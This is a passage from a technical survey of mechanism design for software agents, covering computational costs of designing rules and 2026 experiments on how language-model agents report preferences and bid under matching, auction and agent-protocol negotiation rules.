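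*Social Laws in Alternating Time* (van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge, 2007) expresses the designer's goals in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "two trains are never in the tunnel together". Finding a law that achieves such a goal is again NP-complete. Checking a given law takes only polynomial time in the size of the model, and existing software can do it. The agents can see the full state of the system, so they don't face the uncertainty that makes checking hard for Fitoussi and Tennenholtz. However, the model itself can be very large. If 20 robots can each be in 100 places, the system has 10<sup>40</sup> possible states.

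### Playing under published rules

Even after a designer has found and checked a rule, the agents may still have a lot of work to do. In the telephone auction that paid each winner the amount it bid, for example, MCI had to study its rivals before it could bid well.

In an open system, agents also encounter unfamiliar rules. Guerin's *Applying Game Theory Mechanisms in Open Agent Systems with Complete Information* addresses this problem. An agent that can read the rules must still work out a strategy, so a designer who publishes rules without specifying strategies leaves part of the computation to every visiting agent.

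Guerin proposes publishing a recommended equilibrium with the rules, which can greatly reduce this computation. Suppose that ten agents each have ten strategies. An agent searching for an equilibrium unaided faces 10 billion combinations. If it has a recommended combination and knows everyone's payoffs, it needs only 90 comparisons, one for each of the nine ways each of the ten agents could deviate. In a protocol with many rounds, even a single agent may have too many strategies to try one by one. Guerin provides an algorithm for checking the recommendation, and a form of equilibrium that simplifies the check and still ensures that no agent gains by deviating alone.

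The "complete information" in Guerin's title is a severe restriction for an open system. The designer usually does not know the agents' payoffs, so the recommendation may not be an equilibrium for the agents that arrive. A visitor that knows only its own payoffs can check its own nine deviations but not the other agents' 81, and the recommended strategy may be a poor choice if the others have reason to abandon theirs. A strategy-proof mechanism avoids this problem because it recommends honest reporting, which is right for every type of agent, whatever the others do.

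Reporting honestly can still take a lot of effort. A bidder in a VCG auction of ten items may have to work out a value for each of 1,023 combinations. The auctioneer must then find the set of compatible bids with the highest total, which is NP-hard in general. VCG takes only a few lines to describe, but running it can take far more computation than selling the items one by one.

Some researchers have tried to deter lying by looking for voting rules under which a profitable lie is hard to compute. This is weak protection against software. Conitzer and Sandholm observe in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* that an expert can write an agent's reporting method once and copy it to many agents. NP-hardness also guarantees only that some cases are hard, so the lies that matter in practice may still be easy to find.

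### Which costs each method lowers

Designing rules is the easier task when somebody already knows a short rule with a general proof. The designer can then reuse both whenever the agents change, whereas a computed mechanism may need a new calculation for every new agent or revised probability. If the rule is also strategy-proof, the agents have little to work out beyond their own values. But reusing rules does not make them any easier to discover in the first place, and for many goals nobody has found a good general rule. When Conitzer wrote the dissertation chapter, nobody knew the general form of the revenue-maximising auction for just two items.

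Automated design makes it easier to find a rule for a particular case, as long as there are few agents and types. The same chapter describes a test with one item and two bidders, each equally likely to value it at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The solver in effect reproduced Myerson's auction, with its minimum bid of 0.5. It did not produce Myerson's general formula, so a seller with three bidders would have to run it again. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest solving many such cases and looking for a general rule in the results, which would make that rule easier to discover.

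Worst-case methods can require very little computation from the designer, because the unlisted actions do not enter the calculation. Carroll's client needs only the square root of $c/E$ to choose a share, however many actions are missing from the list. Roughgarden's bound also reduces the computation required of agents, since it holds for drone operators that learn from experience and never work out an equilibrium. Proving the theorem is the hard part, and a designer who changes the assumption about what is missing, for example by allowing the agent to search, needs a new theorem.

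## How language-model agents behave under designed rules

Vickrey proved that bidders in a second-price auction do best to bid honestly, but the auction works as intended only if they do, and people often don't. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 laboratory experiment in which every participant knew exactly what the prize was worth to them. The price should have equalled the second-highest value, but it did in at most 20% of the auctions, and bidding was still poor after 30 rounds. The programme that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals advises them to rank jobs in their true order. A lie could help only about one applicant in 10,000, yet 17% of applicants surveyed said they had submitted a different order.

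Any designer who relies on honest reports faces this problem, whether the rule comes from a general proof or a computer search. Three studies from 2026 tested how language-model agents behave.

### Matching without prices

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents match job seekers with companies, students with high schools, and parents with nurseries. Nobody pays in these markets, so the designer cannot use prices to reward honesty.

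A match is *stable* if nobody would rather be unmatched and no two parties prefer each other to the partners they have. Hoshino and colleagues call it *efficient* if no other match would help one of the proposers (the job seekers, students or parents) without hurting another. These goals can conflict even when just three students apply to three schools with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
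|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | B | A | C |
| Student 2 | A | B | C |
| Student 3 | A | B | C |

School A prefers student 1, then 3, then 2. School B prefers student 2, then 1, then 3. The study compared five mechanisms, each of which asks the students only for a ranking:

- *Deferred acceptance* (DA) sends each student to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Here A keeps student 3 and rejects student 2, who takes B from student 1, who takes A from student 3. Students 1 and 2 end up with their second choices and would both gain by swapping.
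- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* (EADA) looks for applications that blocked somebody else and then failed anyway, such as student 3's application to A. It deletes them and runs DA again. Students 1 and 2 now get their first choices, but student 3 and school A would rather have each other.
- The *Boston mechanism* works like DA except that every acceptance is final. School A takes student 3, B takes student 1, and student 2 is left with C. Student 2 could have had B by ranking it first, so lying pays.
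- *Random serial dictatorship* (RSD) lets the students choose in random order and ignores the schools' preferences.
- *Top trading cycles* (TTC) has each student point to a favourite school and each school point to its favourite student. Student 1 points to B, which points to student 2, who points to A, which points to student 1. Everyone in such a loop gets the school they point to, so students 1 and 2 have in effect traded their priorities.

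| Mechanism | Schools for students 1, 2 and 3 | Always stable if students are honest | Always efficient if students are honest | Strategy-proof for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | A, B, C | yes | no | yes |
| EADA | B, A, C | no | yes | no |
| Boston | B, C, A | no | yes | no |
| RSD | depends on the draw | no | yes | yes |
| TTC | B, A, C | no | yes | yes |

Hoshino and colleagues used five agents on each side, based on either GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off or Gemini 2.5 Flash. All agents knew everyone's preferences, which made strategic lying as easy as possible. For comparison, other agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, either with randomly assigned partners or with partners the proposers chose. For each of the seven kinds of market, the researchers ran 100 trials of every combination of the three settings, five sets of preferences and two models, for a total of 21,000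 trials.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every combination, while negotiation with random partners never did so in more than 60%. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% for negotiation with random partners. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, reaching a stable match in 99% or 100% of trials in three combinations, but most of their results were below 70%. The success of free negotiation depended heavily on the preferences involved.

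The agents were also more honest than people. For DA and EADA, the next table compares agents and people who had the same two sets of preferences and nearly the same instructions. The human figures for RSD come from other experiments, so that comparison is looser.

| Mechanism | Honest reports by people | Honest reports by language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| DA | about 55% | 95% |
| EADA | about 70% | 87% |
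| RSD | 40–60% | 99–100% |

People had been more honest under EADA than under DA, even though only DA is strategy-proof. The agents were more honest under DA, as theory predicts. But they did not follow theory under TTC, which is also strategy-proof. Agents based on Gemini reported honestly less often under TTC than under EADA, mostly in 70% to 90% of cases. Agents based on GPT-5.2 were generally more honest under TTC.

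Because of these lies, TTC produced an efficient match in fewer than half the trials in some versions of the job market, although honest reports would have produced one every time. Lying often got agents a better partner under the Boston mechanism, but it often got them a worse one under EADA, even when preferences made a profitable lie possible. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the more complicated rules or had outsmarted themselves. Agents were almost perfectly honest under RSD, the simplest of the five rules.

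The setting also affected the results. On average, honest reporting was about 4 percentage points lower in the job market than in the school and nursery versions of the same problem, and efficiency was nearly 7 points lower.

Some agents mentioned the names of mechanisms or their dominant strategies, although their instructions contained neither. Hoshino and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the theory behind a mechanism so that future models can learn it. But DA and RSD are textbook procedures, and if agents are honest partly because they remember the theory, they may do worse under a new rule.

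### Obvious strategy-proofness

A bidder in a second-price auction has to go through the possible rival bids case by case to see why bidding their true value is best. Li gives the example of someone who values an item at $40 and is tempted to bid $50 because that would win more often, without noticing that the extra wins would all cost more than $40.

In a rising-price auction, also called a clock auction, bidders decide at each price whether to stay or leave for good. The last one left pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Suppose a bidder values the item at $40. Leaving at $30 earns nothing, while staying until $40 may earn a profit and earns nothing at worst. At $41, staying risks a loss with no chance of a profit. The bidder can see what to do at each price without considering what rivals might bid.

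Li calls a strategy $s_i$ *obviously dominant* if it passes the following test against every alternative $s_i'$, at any point where the two first differ:

$$\min_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \;\geq\; \max_{s_{-i}} u_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

A strategy is obviously dominant if the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it, considering everything the other agents might do given what has happened so far. Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same behaviour by the others, one case at a time. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honest play is obviously dominant for every type of agent.

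The rising-price auction passes this test, but the sealed-bid auction doesn't. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder who values the item at $40 and bids that amount may lose and earn nothing, while a bid of $50 would earn $40 if the rivals bid nothing. In the 1987 experiment, the price matched the theory in 76% of rising-price auctions.

Agents can also recognise the right strategy in such a mechanism without knowing all its rules. In a 2017 American spectrum auction, the regulator bought broadcasting rights from television stations by making each one a series of falling offers. It computed these offers subject to as many as 2.7 million interference constraints, and most stations could not check the calculation. A station could still see that it should stay in until the offer fell below what its rights were worth to it.

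### The same auction in two formats

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether the rising-price format also helps language models. Three agents competed for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each of them, either by submitting sealed bids under the second-price rule or by choosing when to drop out as the price rose in 50-cent steps. The agents did not learn when another bidder dropped out, so the rising price gave them no information about their rivals. The table shows how far below its true value each model bid or dropped out, on average.

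| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

High and low bids cancel out in these averages. Claude's sealed bids look nearly honest in the table, but each bid was above or below the true value by about $2 on average.

These models bid too little in second-price auctions, where people tend to bid too much. This may be because the most common plan they wrote before bidding was to bid just under the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o followed this plan regardless of the payment rule, bidding on average 82% of its value when the winner paid the highest bid and 88% when the winner paid the second- or third-highest. Switching GPT-4o agents to the second-price rule would therefore have done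 very little to make them bid their true values.

The rising price clearly helped, but obvious strategy-proofness may not be the whole reason. In an earlier experiment with people that Zhu and colleagues cite, seeing the clock and learning when rivals dropped out both improved bidding, while deciding step by step had no significant effect of its own. The format also requires more calls to the model, because an agent with a value of $40 may have to make about 80 decisions instead of one, each in a separate call.

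Many other mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. Deferred acceptance (DA) has one only if the schools' preferences meet a special condition. Zhu and colleagues built one for four students and four schools, in which a student answers whether a given school is their favourite among those left. Claude got 8.2% of these decisions wrong and Gemma 1.4%, while GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors. Errors in single answers are not comparable with errors in full rankings, so these results do not show whether the step-by-step version improved honesty.

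### Telling agents why honesty is safe

A designer can also change the explanation without changing the format. When agents submitted full rankings under DA, they put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order, or about one wrong pair in every four rankings. When Zhu and colleagues added a short note explaining that a rejection only moves the student on to the next choice, the error rate fell to 0.2%, or about one wrong pair in every 80 rankings.

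A similar note for the sealed-bid auction explained that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. The average error, counting both overbids and underbids, fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after a winning bid and after a losing bid reduced it to $1.29.

Several other additions made the agents' rankings worse.

| Addition to the instructions | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
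|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Why a rejection does no harm | 0.2% |
| The possible outcomes, step by step | 1.7% |
| Think one rejection ahead | 7.8% |
| Consider what the other students will do | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others expect you to do | 9.1% |
| Act as someone who dislikes risk | 18.8% |

Harmful prompt additions are a particular problem in an open system, where each agent's owner writes its instructions. A designer can publish a helpful note with the rules but cannot stop an owner from telling an agent to be cautious or to outguess its rivals.

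The designer also can't tell whether a note has worked by reading the agents' explanations. Bids improved after agents received the auction note, but none of their 600 bidding plans repeated its point. Asking agents to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, with no detectable improvement in the bids.

### A reworded rule and newer models

Zhu and colleagues chose the four models in these tests, which date from 2024 and early 2025, because they still made enough mistakes to study. The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these models' sealed bids missed the true value by an average of only 3 cents, so there was almost nothing for the helpful notes to improve.

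One rewording of the rule brought back large errors. The new text gave each bidder a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by anyone else, and said that a bidder who offered more than this price would win and pay it. This is the same rule as in the earlier wording, which said that the winner pays the second-highest bid. Research on making strategy-proofness easier for people to see inspired the new wording.

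GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid honestly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value, was now off by $8.70. Many of Claude's plans contained a correct formal derivation of the best bid for a different auction, one in which winners pay what they bid. With three bidders, that bid is two thirds of the item's value.

Being able to derive an equilibrium therefore did not prevent Claude Sonnet 5 from making this mistake. Any test would detect an older model that is off by a few dollars in every auction, but Claude Sonnet 5 would have passed every test that used the usual wording.

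### Negotiating over agent protocols

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that both standards define how messages travel but do nothing to make the resulting deals efficient or honest.

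Researchers have written the rules of bargaining and of a second-price auction as formats for Agent2Agent (A2A) messages. An offer, for example, must include its turn number and the deadline. A checking program between the agents sends back any message that breaks the rules, much as Minsky and Ungureanu's controllers block an invalid query.

In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. In the basic version, one agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each takes the good it prefers, their total value is 400, the maximum. Splitting both goods equally looks fair but yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each of two older, fairly small models. The table shows the average total value as a share of the maximum, counting failed negotiations as zero.

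| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 67.8% | 71.1% |
| Fixed message format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The agents fell about 30% short of the maximum in free conversation. The fixed format recovered 8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 for Llama 4 Scout, but part of this gain came from how the researchers counted agreements. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to fail in three free conversations, but the transcripts showed that two of them had ended in agreement. If those deals were about average, the model's true score in free conversation was closer to 73%. The deals it reached were hardly better with the format (75.8%) than without it (75.3%), but Llama 4 Scout's improved from 76.1% to 83.5%.

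The checks recovered very little on average. They raised the score by 2.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 0.7 for Llama 4 Scout, and with 30 trials per condition, either difference could easily be chance. Their clearest effect was to make Llama 3.1 8B's results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation from 15.2 points to 8.3. For Llama 4 Scout it fell only from 6.6 to 5.8. The limited effect is not surprising, since an equal split breaks no rule and therefore passes the checks.

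In all 30 trials of the auction task with each model, the item went to the bidder who valued it most, at 90. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid anywhere from 75 to 100. The outcome was the same because all these bids were above the next bidder's value, which was 65 in the example given. If another bidder had valued the item at 80 and bid honestly, a bid of 75 would have lost it to someone who valued it less. Monitoring only who won would have shown no difference between the models, and the checking program could not have detected one either, because it has no access to the bidders' values.

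In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to a flaw in their set-up. They also never paired different models, although A2A exists largely to connect agents from different makers.

### What a test adds to a proof

The proof for the second-price auction concerns the moves and their outcomes, which are the same whatever the wording, but a language-model agent responds to the wording. It may apply a strategy it learned from a different auction, or behave differently because the text mentions jobs instead of schools. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so a designer has to test the actual wording on actual models.

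A single test can show that a rule fails with a particular model and wording, but a successful test does not show that the rule will work with others, since the agents may be responding to features of the text that nobody varied. In an open system, the designer does not know which models will join, and an owner can replace an agent's model without telling anyone. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that such an upgrade could change how an agent negotiates with no sign in the protocol. Testing the most widely used models under several wordings would catch some of these failures, but the designer would have to repeat the tests as models change.

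How useful a proof remains when some agents make mistakes depends on what it assumes about the others. In a second-price auction, a rival that bids badly may win an item it should have lost, but every other bidder still does best to bid honestly. By contrast, under the computed rule for the bridge, a second agent with a high value is only just willing to be honest, so it would gain by lying if the model acting for the first agent sometimes reported a low value as high.
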